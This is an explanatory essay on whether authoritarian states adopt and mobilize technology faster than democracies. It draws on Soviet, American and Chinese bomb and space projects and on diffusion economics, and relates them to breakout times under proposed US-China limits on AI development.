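# Whether authoritarian states adopt and mobilize new technologies faster than democracies

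## What is being compared when we ask which kind of state is faster?

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether authoritarian states adopt new technology faster than democracies, and Soviet history offers evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, but over the following decades it fell far behind the United States in computers. One view is that a government moves faster when it can command its factories and scientists instead of having to persuade them. Another is that command works for a rocket but fails for a technology that millions of people must learn to use. The dispute now has practical importance because researchers have begun to design agreements under which the United States and China would limit the development of AI, and the safety of such an agreement depends on how fast either country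 could break it.

The comparison is difficult partly because "faster" covers several processes and partly because "authoritarian" tends to stand for several features of a country at once.

### Invention, adoption, diffusion and mobilization

Invention means making something new to the world. Adoption is the first use of a technology in a country, or by a given user. Diffusion is its spread through a country's firms, offices and households after that first use. Mobilization is the deliberate, fast shift of money, people and materials to one technical goal. A crash project, such as building a first atomic bomb, is a mobilization with one customer and first claim on resources.

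A country can lead in the early industrial use of a technology it did not invent, as the Soviet Union did with continuous casting, in which a mill turns molten steel into semi-finished slabs in one unbroken step. Time's *Tower of Steel*, a news article from the early 1960s, traced the idea to Henry Bessemer in nineteenth-century Britain and the working process to Germany in the 1930s. Yet the Soviet Union reported casting nearly a million tons this way in a year, about half of the world total, while U.S. Steel, the largest American steelmaker, was only announcing that it would adopt the process.

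However, an early start does not guarantee quick diffusion. In *Diffusion Performance of Major Steel-Making Countries*, Poznanski (1990) compared how fast one radical steelmaking technology spread in the industrial market economies, in "quasi-market" economies including India, and in the planned economies of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The planned economies were clearly slower. One technology in one industry is not enough evidence for a general claim about planning, but Soviet planners gave steel high priority, so neglect is unlikely to explain the slow diffusion.

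Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases an argument about national power on this distinction. Most assessments of a country's technological strength count breakthroughs, patents and research spending. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that such counts mislead when a country is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which Ding calls a diffusion deficit. Ding argues that this is why Western observers overestimated the postwar Soviet Union, and *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) makes the case at greater length. Ding also grants that the two abilities often go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it and foreigners find it hard to absorb a technique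 without the unwritten know-how of the people who developed it. A diffusion deficit therefore has to be demonstrated for each country.

A lagging country can also gain from a leading country's methods when they are published, copied or leaked. This knowledge transfer from the leader can be very large. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of high-income countries' growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain) came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is even roughly right, a country's own record of invention is a poor guide to the technology it can use.

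How much diffusion matters depends on the technology. A satellite launcher has one customer, and the work is largely done once it flies. Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, with uses in nearly every sector. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, defined such technologies by three properties: many other industries use them as an input, they have much room to improve, and each improvement makes research in the industries that use them more productive. Economists call the last property innovational complementarity. For example, a better chip lets a machine-tool maker design a better lathe, and demand for the lathe then pays for work on the next chip. The gains arrive only as users reorganize around the technology, so the first country to build a computer may not be the first to grow rich from computing. Bresnahan and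 Trajtenberg did not assume that markets manage this process well, because a chipmaker and a toolmaker that deal only through arm's-length sales may each wait for the other to innovate first.

### Regime, economy, capacity and income

When people ask which "kind of state" is faster, they combine four features of a country. Regime type is how a country chooses and removes its rulers. The economic system, which is separate from regime type, determines whether planners or buyers and sellers decide what factories make. State capacity is the government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes raising taxes, getting truthful reports from its officials and finishing what it starts to build. Income matters because rich countries can buy new equipment sooner and have more people trained to run it. But the effect of income can reverse, and Ding points to what the economic historian Alexander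 Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness, which sometimes let latecomers spread a technology faster than the pioneers did.

| | Regime type | Economic system | State capacity | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | One-party state | Planned | High for a few priorities, weak elsewhere | Well below the American level |
| China today | One-party state | Mostly market, with heavy state direction | High, uneven between localities | Well below the American level |
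| United Arab Emirates | Federation of hereditary monarchies | Market, with large state-owned firms and funds | High, over a small population | High |
| United States | Democracy | Market | High, but split among branches and levels of government | High |

The Soviet Union and the United States differed in regime, economic system and income, so Soviet failures in computing might reflect any of the three. Today's China has kept one-party rule but dropped most central planning, which makes it weak evidence about planning and better evidence about what a ruling party can do with a market economy. The United Arab Emirates is authoritarian, rich and market-based. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the countries that staked their AI ambitions on access to more compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models. If the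 Emirates put AI to use quickly, central planning can't be the cause, but income, small size and an able administration all could be.

Democracies can also command industry. In 1942 the US government stopped the manufacture of civilian cars so that the plants could turn to war production, without suspending elections. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project", a scenario in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Democracies and authoritarian states may therefore behave more alike in an emergency than in ordinary years. The remaining difference is how large a shock a democracy needs before it acts this way, and how long it takes to make the switch.

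### The command argument and the diffusion argument

The command argument is that central authority over industry makes a state faster, because leaders can choose a goal, direct money, engineers and materials to it by order, and overrule the firms, courts and residents who would otherwise slow the work.

According to the diffusion argument, decentralized market economies spread general-purpose technologies faster and more deeply. Nobody knows in advance how each trade could use such a technology, and competing firms that keep their gains have more reason to find out than managers who must meet a plan.

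Both can be true, since the first is mainly about mobilization and the second about diffusion. The diffusion argument concerns long-run economic growth, and Ding told the commission that it has less bearing on military power, prestige or control over supply chains, where counting breakthroughs may be the right method. Sputnik and the Soviet computer industry are therefore less contradictory than they seem.

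One argument concerns authority over industry and the other concerns markets, so neither is strictly about elections. They support a claim about democracies only if authoritarian governments command more of their industry, or democracies leave more of theirs alone. The Soviet Union and the United States of the 1970s fit this assumption well, but China and the Emirates today fit it only in part.

### Breakout, and the Iran deal behind the idea

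A breakout is a state's move past an agreed limit on AI development, openly or in secret. Breakout time is how long the state takes to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break out.

The limit itself would probably apply to compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, caps the computation used to train a model. Computation serves as a proxy for what the model can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Monitoring would start at 10²² arithmetic operations, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week. Passing the limit and reaching the dangerous capability are therefore separate events, and a breakout estimate has to include the time between them.

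The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a country that enriches uranium would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was designed to meet a target breakout time. The Obama White House, in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at 12 months or more after it. To lengthen it, Iran cut its uranium stockpile by 98 percent, reduced its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104 and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, against about 90 percent for a weapon. The cap on enrichment did more than those percentages suggest, because a country that enriches uranium to 20 percent has already done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90 percent, as the Arms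 Control Association explains in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted Iran to need a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, because other governments would need about that long to act. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), cites Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, who wrote that the goal was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits the next year, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week". State Department officials said that even a full return to the limits would no longer restore the one-year margin, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better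 centrifuges.

Breakout time had three known faults as a measure, and the last two carry over to AI. First, it covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, and former US officials thought that building the weapon might take about another year. Second, it measured capacity but not intent. The Arms Control Association observed that Iran's breakout time shrank through 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a weapon. Third, the one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although US officials had long thought a secret site more likely. The AI definition avoids the first fault because it measures the time until a state has the capability itself.

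### Why signatories care about a slow breakout

A country that signs a limit is betting that the other side's breakout would be slow enough to catch and answer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a mutual pause, states the condition exactly. Let D be the delay before the compliant country detects a secret advance, and ℓ the further time it needs to restart its own program. If the leading country is the compliant one, it keeps its lead only if

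D + ℓ < T,

where T is the time the lagging country needs to draw level with a leader that is standing still. T is a breakout time with the leader's paused capability as the target. (The condition also holds if the pause is due to end before T has run out.)

In Gan's worked example, the laggard starts six months behind, close to the seven-month lead that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes to American models over Chinese ones. T is 12 months when the pause begins. Both countries keep installing chips while they comply, so a country that starts cheating later has more of them, and T falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation are therefore fast enough at signing but too slow a year later. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that finds a prohibited model only after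 someone has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning". Gan's scenario is illustrative, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact figures.

Routine treaty clauses also depend on guesses about speed. Finke recommends that a country withdrawing from a limit give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If an outsider acquires the chips and starts to build, members must be free to resume the restricted work before its site is running. If a state learned to build in two months, a four-month notice period would restrict its rivals for too long.

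Overestimating the speed of a breakout can also prevent an agreement that would have held. In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available for a response, so halving that time doubles the monitoring, and neither country will sign if the monitoring becomes too burdensome. Daley adds that inspection reveals secrets, because a monitor who checks how a rival uses its chips also learns how quickly that rival can mobilize them.

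Plan A, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in 2026, is the most detailed current proposal. It would have the United States and China pause frontier AI development in 2035 and resume in 2040. The plan relies on a slow breakout. Rodriguez and Cox summarize its premise as being that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners acknowledge that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty".

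Gan's model has a generic leader and follower and doesn't account for how either country is governed. If the command argument holds for breakouts, the model makes the agreement look safer for Washington than it is, because China could move sooner than a generic follower and American inspectors would have less time than in the model. If speed depends more on the chips, firms and engineers that a market economy has already accumulated, Beijing has more reason to worry than Washington.

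## Does central command make crash projects faster?

Central authority should be most likely to save time on projects such as building a first atomic bomb or landing on the Moon, because their success doesn't depend on widespread adoption.

### How command saves time and how it wastes it

The most familiar argument for central command is that fewer people can block a project, but this also makes bad projects harder to stop. In a democracy, a large project needs money from the legislature and permits from local authorities, losing bidders can challenge its contracts in court, and an election can reopen all of these decisions. A dictator can skip most of these steps. Juan Perón, who ruled Argentina until 1955, alienated the country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who said he had nuclear secrets. Iraq's bomb project suffered in a similar way after Saddam Hussein's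 son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took it over in May 1987. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), Kamel abruptly abandoned the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium for gas centrifuges and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. By the end of the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars, and the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium.

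Central command also lets a government take scarce inputs without bidding for them. A government that buys engineers, steel and electricity on a market has to outbid other users, which pushes up the price. After 1945, the Soviet government sent prisoners to build its nuclear sites while much of the western part of the country was still in ruins.

Priority projects usually also get a standing first claim on resources. If a bomb project and another factory need the same machine tool, the bomb project gets it without further debate. This can help more than extra money, because a project with a thousand inputs has to wait for the slowest one. However, a first claim works only for a handful of projects at once. It also gives managers a reason to hide trouble, because admitting a delay may lose them the privilege, or worse. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, quoted in Outside the Beltway's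 *Iran Nukes*, says that officials without civil-service protection "learn to keep their heads down", so pressure from above produces sloth and blame shifting. The leader then learns late that a design is failing, when it is expensive to change.

A fourth power is the ability to override people who lose from a project, such as villagers on the site or a ministry that has to give up its best laboratory. But a government strong enough to do this can also coerce its own scientists, who then have to think about how loyal they look. Kamel, who owed his job to family ties, intimidated Iraq's scientists with unrealistic deadlines. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, describes a more recent case involving hypersonic missiles. Viktor Kudryavtsev, an internationally known expert on hypersonic flight, was arrested for treason in 2018 over public research with European colleagues. The collaborations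 were legal, and Russian institutes had paid for some of them.

Finally, an authoritarian state can keep a project secret, so rivals don't respond and opponents at home don't organize. But secrecy also makes it harder to find out who is competent, as Gaurav Kampani points out in a scholarly exchange on Hymans's work, McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013). Political leaders are generalists who can't judge a physicist's promises, so they depend on other experts to check them. A secret program operates outside the institutions that normally do this. Perón's trust in Richter shows how badly a ruler can choose without such checks.

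### Bombs, satellites and the Moon

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans measures each bomb project from the government's decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test. The table uses those figures, which are counted by calendar year, for the bomb projects. It dates the space projects from their official approval or announcement.

| Project | Decision | Result | Time taken | Main help from abroad |
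|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb | 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years | British research, refugee scientists |
| Soviet bomb | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Espionage, captured uranium |
| British bomb | 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years | Wartime work at Los Alamos |
| French bomb | December 1954 | February 1960 | 6 years | Wartime work in Canada |
| Chinese bomb | 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years | Soviet equipment and training |
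| Soviet satellite | January 1956 | October 1957 | 1 year 8 months | German rocket technology |
| American satellite | July 1955 | January 1958 | 2 years 6 months | German rocket engineers |
| Chinese satellite | May 1958 | April 1970 | 12 years | Soviet missiles and training |
| American Moon landing | May 1961 | July 1969 | 8 years 2 months | German rocket engineers |
| Soviet Moon landing | August 1964 | Abandoned in 1974 | Never | Little |

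The three democracies took five years on average to build a bomb, and the two communist states took six and a half. Five cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they do show that democracies aren't hopelessly slow at this kind of work. The Soviet result is still impressive, because the country took two years less than Britain despite being far poorer and having just lost more than twenty million people in the war.

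The start dates are partly a matter of judgment. American and Soviet physicists were both doing government-funded bomb research before the dates in the table. For China, Hymans counts nine years from the 1955 decision, while Hibbs gives about five, presumably because Hibbs starts counting later. This four-year difference for one country is larger than the gap between the two groups' averages.

The United States was hardly racing to launch a satellite before Sputnik, the most famous example used to argue that central command makes crash projects faster. In 1955 Washington chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch its satellite, partly to avoid disturbing work on military missiles. It passed over an Army team under Wernher von Braun, which in September 1956 flew a rocket that could probably have reached orbit with a live final stage. The Army got permission to launch a satellite only on November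 8, 1957, a month after Sputnik, and put one in orbit 84 days later. Sputnik rode on an intercontinental missile that the Soviet government had ordered in 1954 to carry a nuclear warhead, so most of the work behind the launch came before the decision to launch a satellite.

In the race to the Moon, however, the democracy was faster. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and Congress paid for it in open votes. At its peak in 1966, NASA took more than 4 percent of federal spending. Soviet leaders approved their own landing only in August 1964 and divided the lunar work between rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet rockets, fell out with the leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use, and had to get engines from a bureau that had built aircraft engines. The resulting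 N1 rocket failed on all four of its flights. Soviet leaders let such quarrels go on for years, although a central authority is supposed to settle them quickly.

### What the latecomers gained from others

Every later atomic bomb project had an advantage over the first, because its leaders knew that a bomb would work. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, had to fund several ways of producing bomb material because nobody knew which would succeed. It finished its uranium and plutonium bombs at almost the same time. In August 1945 the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report, from which any country could learn which methods had worked.

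The Soviet Union gained much more than this. Spies including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved one or two years. Soviet teams also found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany when the Soviet Union had little of its own. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this had saved about a year. The two savings can't simply be added together, because the bomb required both a design and plutonium, which is made from uranium. Without the spies but with the German uranium, the Soviet project would probably have taken five or six years, about as long as the British and French ones.

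China received help openly from an ally, the Soviet Union. Under a 1957 agreement, the Soviets supplied training, technical documents and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. They then refused to hand over a promised sample bomb and withdrew their experts in 1960, so Chinese scientists had to finish the plant and design the bomb themselves. Nobody can say how long the project would have taken without Soviet help, but it would certainly have taken more than nine years.

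The value of foreign help depends on how well the recipient can use it. Hymans argues that badly managed projects gain much less from foreign assistance than well-managed ones and may even end up worse off. Western programs for peaceful nuclear research gave Yugoslavia's physicists contacts abroad, and many of them left, so when Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the people who might have built it were gone. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the exchange in McAllister and colleagues, doubts that Yugoslavia was typical and thinks that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more foreign training. Hymans replied that statistical tests by Alexander Montgomery support his own view. Even if Fuhrmann is right, the Soviet project is a poor guide to how much leaked designs would help an average dictatorship, since Kurchatov's physicists were already among the best in the world.

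### Hymans on why later bomb projects were slow

Hymans found that newer nuclear powers took longer to get the bomb than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if technology were the main obstacle. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 projects on which a government had definitely decided to pursue a bomb, adapted from a list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched from 1970 on, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, after an average of about 17 years. Iran's was unresolved, and the other six governments had given up, Libya after 33 years.

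Hymans considers several ordinary explanations and finds them insufficient. Most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they started, whereas the first three had to invent the field. The choice between uranium and plutonium doesn't explain why some projects were faster, either. A leader's determination helps less than one might expect, and France is the best example. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided to build a bomb in December 1954, several of his successors tried to set the decision aside, and France still tested one in February 1960.

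Hymans's own explanation is how the projects were managed. Nuclear scientists work well when they have ample resources, control how they do their work and feel committed to the project, usually out of national pride. Whether they get these conditions depends largely on the type of state they work for. Rules and professional standards limit what a leader can do to an official in a legal-rational state, a term Hymans takes from Max Weber. In a neo-patrimonial state, officials hold their posts by the ruler's favor, and nothing protects a laboratory from a ruler or a ruler's relative who wants faster results. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that relatively well-institutionalized states had run most of the projects up to the 1960s, and that neo-patrimonial states had made most of the attempts since about 1970.

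On Hymans's account, a ruler's freedom to intervene slows the project, which contradicts part of the argument for central command. But his account doesn't separate democracies from dictatorships. A dictatorship with a professional civil service could do well, and apartheid South Africa, which denied most of its people the vote, was the one really efficient case after 1970, building a bomb in five years.

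The two most important authoritarian cases fit Hymans's theory badly. Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial and yet ran the second-fastest project in history. Mao's China was also neo-patrimonial. The United States ran the fastest project but scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough check. Fuhrmann thinks the obvious reason for American speed is that the United States was fighting the largest war in history.

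Hymans answered that institutions create tendencies that unusual people can overcome. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the bomb's scientists from political interference. The party was also divided, and the project did best when the faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which favored orderly administration, had more power than Mao's. The Soviet leadership also gave its nuclear scientists more freedom than other scientists had. Stalin's government reportedly canceled a 1949 conference meant to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, because physicists had warned Lavrenti Beria, the longtime secret-police chief who ran the project, that the bomb depended on both. Biologists had no such protection, and the party had suppressed genetics in 1948.

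The reply preserves the claim about management but weakens the one about institutions. If a dictatorship can shield the few projects it cares about most, the general quality of its institutions is a poor guide to how fast its next project will go. Kampani also points out that Saddam left Iraq's scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. This was partly because their own chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, restricted the flow of information between teams and rejected a proven enrichment method in favor of one he chose. Iraq was also short of technicians and industry, yet the same regime succeeded in making ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. Meddling by rulers therefore seems to be one of several causes of delay, and perhaps not the largest in poor countries.

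Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, identified the decisions to accelerate in every nuclear weapons program and estimated statistically what makes such a decision more likely at a given time. Threats from abroad help explain why governments start programs, but domestic institutions matter more for when they speed them up. Governments with a more independent nuclear agency were more likely to accelerate, and those with weak civilian control over the military were less likely. Koch measured decisions, which can take years to have any effect. Pakistan's leaders decided to speed up their program in 1975 and again in 1977, but it did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1983. Still, the result on independent agencies supports Hymans, and the result on military control counts against the idea that more militarized states push their nuclear programs harder.

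### Evangelista on how weapons begin

Hymans measures time from the point when a government has made its decision. Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) examines how the United States and the Soviet Union reached such decisions. Evangelista divides the process in each country into five stages, which Potter, Bidgood and colleagues list in *Death Dust*, a history of radiological weapons.

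In the American stages, scientists or officers have an idea ("technocratic initiative"), win allies in the services and the laboratories ("consensus building"), and advertise it to politicians ("promotion"). Then an outside event makes it look necessary ("open window") and the leadership endorses it ("high-level endorsement"). Evangelista's main case is the tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller bomb for use on the battlefield. He notes in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (1989) that even the Army's staff college barely considered it in the late 1940s. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists argued for it, and the Korean War gave them their opening. American forces had secretly deployed some of these weapons by the spring of 1952, more than a year before the government adopted the policy that justified them.

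In the Soviet Union the stages were, in order, "stifled initiative," "preparatory measures," "high-level response," "mobilization" and "mass production." Secrecy kept design teams apart, and they had little freedom to pursue their own ideas, so proposals from below made no progress. Research continued at a low level until the leadership noticed what the Americans were doing and ordered a response, and industry then mobilized on a large scale. Evangelista's Cornell dissertation, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, used the contrast with the United States to propose a form of arms control. The United States would hold back on new kinds of weapons, where it tended to lead, and the Soviet Union would give up some of its advantage in numbers.

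Sputnik fits this pattern. Korolev and Mikhail Tikhonravov had pressed for a satellite for years, but the leadership agreed only in August 1955, days after the United States announced plans for its own. The copied bomb of 1949 fits too, because Soviet physicists had a better design, which they tested in 1951, but Beria preferred the one the Americans had already shown to work. Soviet designers were also cautious with ordinary weapons. Alexander (1978), in *The process of Soviet weapons design*, found simple equipment, shared parts and small improvements from one model to the next, and attributed these habits to Soviet institutions rather than a shortage of resources. On this evidence, central command was better at catching up along a known path than at choosing a new one.

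Potter and colleagues offer a partial test with radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The programs' origins match Evangelista's account. American scientists promoted the idea with little reference to any foreign threat, while the Soviet work began out of worry about American interest. Both countries tested prototypes and deployed none. The Soviet program ran for about ten years from 1947 and lost ground partly because its advocates left and partly because of bureaucratic barriers inside the military-industrial complex. Evidently, officials could block projects in a centralized state too. Soviet design bureaus could also apply for money for long-term research, so initiative from below had somewhat more room than the label "stifled" implies.

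Evangelista's contrast suggests that timelines starting at the formal decision leave out earlier delays in both countries. They omit much of the arguing in the United States and the years in which good ideas went unused in the Soviet Union. Breakout time has the same limitation because it also starts at the decision. The Soviet pattern does not necessarily apply to other authoritarian states. Chatham House, the London think tank, calls Russia "an outlier among major powers" for its top-down model of innovation, which implies that China's model is different.

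### Priority without dictatorship

In the Manhattan Project, a democracy used the kinds of powers that are supposed to make dictatorships faster at crash projects. The government evicted about 1,500 people from the farming towns around Hanford, in Washington State, to build plutonium reactors. It gave the project the highest priority rating for scarce materials, and when copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make coils for the magnets used to enrich uranium. Most members of Congress approved the funding without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

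Democracies have also run crash projects in peacetime, without the suspension of normal politics that a world war can bring. Britain and France both built their atomic bombs this way. Clement Attlee's government kept its decision from most of the cabinet and hid about £100 million of spending from Parliament. In France, officials carried on while prime ministers hesitated. The United States ran Apollo without secrecy. Democracies can therefore give a project first claim on money and people, and keep it going through changes of government, without being at war, although in each of these cases a foreign rival or a loss of standing helped persuade them.

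All five democracies on Hymans's list, including Israel and India, got the bomb or, in India's case, a nuclear explosive. The six projects that governments abandoned had all run mostly or entirely under authoritarian rule. This comparison exaggerates the effect of regime type, because the later countries were also poorer and faced export controls and American pressure, which is why South Korea gave up. Still, it suggests that authoritarian rule makes outcomes more variable. An able organization can build a bomb in four years if the ruler leaves it alone, but someone like Kamel can use the same concentrated power to ruin a project that was making progress.

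The fast projects all had priority and a capable technical organization, and the later ones also borrowed a great deal of knowledge. None of these requires a dictatorship. Authoritarian leaders probably have an advantage before a project begins, because they can give it priority without first persuading a legislature or waiting for a shock like Sputnik. But they have to want to use that advantage, and in the race to the Moon, Soviet leaders let three years go by before they did.

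## Why might market economies spread a general-purpose technology faster?

A government can order every factory to install electric motors, but it can't work out how each factory should use them. American factories in the 1880s typically ran on one large steam engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine with one big motor, kept the belts and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Factory owners took decades to learn this. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and nearly 80 percent by 1929.

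The diffusion argument tries to explain why market economies get through this slow period sooner, using four mechanisms: users find good uses, firms that ignore those uses lose out to competitors, suppliers learn from their customers, and broad training lets ordinary firms follow the leading ones.

### Scattered knowledge, competition and suppliers

The argument starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about central planning rather than new technology. Hayek argued that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy needs to use its resources well. One person knows that a machine stands idle half the day, another that a ship is about to sail half empty, and these facts soon change. A planning board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality and so leave out details on which a good decision may depend.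 Hayek concluded that such decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

That person also has to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Tens of thousands of users then economize on tin, and hardly any of them need to know why it became scarce.

The same reasoning applies to a new machine. A foreman knows which job holds up all the others and which worker could run the new equipment, but ministry officials don't. Hayek conceded, however, that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that someone still has to choose them. So his argument is compatible with the success of the Soviet bomb project, where the scarce knowledge was mostly physics and engineering. His argument also leaves a gap, because a high price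 gives people a reason to save tin but doesn't show them how to reorganize a factory.

Competition gives firms a reason to adopt better methods. A firm that finds a cheaper method can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals, which then have to copy the method or shrink. A Soviet plant had assigned customers, and its ministry usually covered its losses, so a manager who ignored a good method risked little. A manager who stopped production to install new equipment might miss the year's output target and lose a bonus. However, competitive pressure exists only where firms can fail and newcomers can enter, which isn't the case in many industries in market economies. Competition can even delay adoption, since a firm that waits can let its rivals make the early mistakes.

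Suppliers spread what they learn from one customer to others. In the nineteenth century, American machine-tool makers solved problems for gun factories and then sold the improved tools to makers of sewing machines and later bicycles. These customers did not need to know about one another. A supplier that must win orders has a strong reason to listen to complaints, whereas a Soviet supplier had less reason to because its customers were glad to receive anything. But markets do not guarantee this kind of learning. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that a supplier and a user may each wait for the other to innovate.

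### Ding's theory of skills

Jeffrey Ding sees training as the way to close these gaps. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that the countries that became economic leaders after past technological revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology across their whole economy. He credits their "skill infrastructure", his term for education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to work with the technology. Such training makes up for shortages of talent. It also helps the makers and users of a technology share information, which reduces the problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

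The institutions differed from one period to the next. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable on the book in the journal Asia Policy, Ding cites Britain's mechanics' institutes, which taught working people in evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and university computer science degrees in the late twentieth century. Both gave ordinary firms access to people who could adapt other people's inventions.

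Ding mainly argues against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries. A government that believes this will support star inventors and try to keep their discoveries from leaking abroad. Japan seemed to confirm the theory in the 1980s, when it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that Japan did not overtake the United States because its productivity fell far behind in the industries that used information technology heavily, even though it grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced the technology.

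In the same interview, Ding accepts that central direction may help to spread some technologies, such as high-speed rail. A railway needs only one network and a few operators. But he argues that a general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized businesses, and that market forces have to bring it there.

The book's main historical comparisons can show that broad training matters, but they are among Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan, which all had market economies, so they can't test whether markets spread technology faster than planners do. Ding's evidence for that claim is the Soviet Union, one of the two cases in his article on the diffusion deficit. But the Soviet Union did not lack engineers. By the 1970s it was graduating several times as many each year as the United States, although many had narrow specialties. If its factories were still slow to take up new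 methods, the more likely reason is that their managers had little to gain from adopting them.

### A late start and low use are different problems

A country can lag because a technology arrives late or because few people use it much after it arrives. Economists have measured both. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention.

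Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on the same number of technologies and countries to separate how late countries adopted a technology from how intensively they used it. Curves of telephone calls relative to national output over time have roughly the same shape in different countries. The curve is shifted to the right for a country that adopted the telephone late, and down for a country that uses telephones less. Rich countries buy more of almost everything, so Comin and Mestieri assumed that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income and removed that effect. Differences in intensity of use then account for 44 percent of the differences in income per person between countries. When they instead estimated the effect of income from American data, the figure was 52 percent.

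Adoption delays have become more alike across countries, with the spread shrinking by two years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Comin and Mestieri found no such narrowing in how intensively countries used the technologies. Their later study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the gap in use between Western and other countries had widened. Mechanized cotton spindles took 130 years on average to reach a country, which then used them at a little over 80 percent of the Western level. The internet took six years, but the average country used it at less than half the Western level.

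The gap in use may now be closing. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable-energy ones. It found that the gap was still wider for most newer technologies but began to shrink for those that appeared after 2000.

These results support Ding's choice of what to measure, because the date of first use is now a fairly weak guide to how much a country gets from a technology. They don't test why use differs. The 2017 study explicitly leaves that question open, and its "non-Western" group includes both planned economies and poor countries with market economies.

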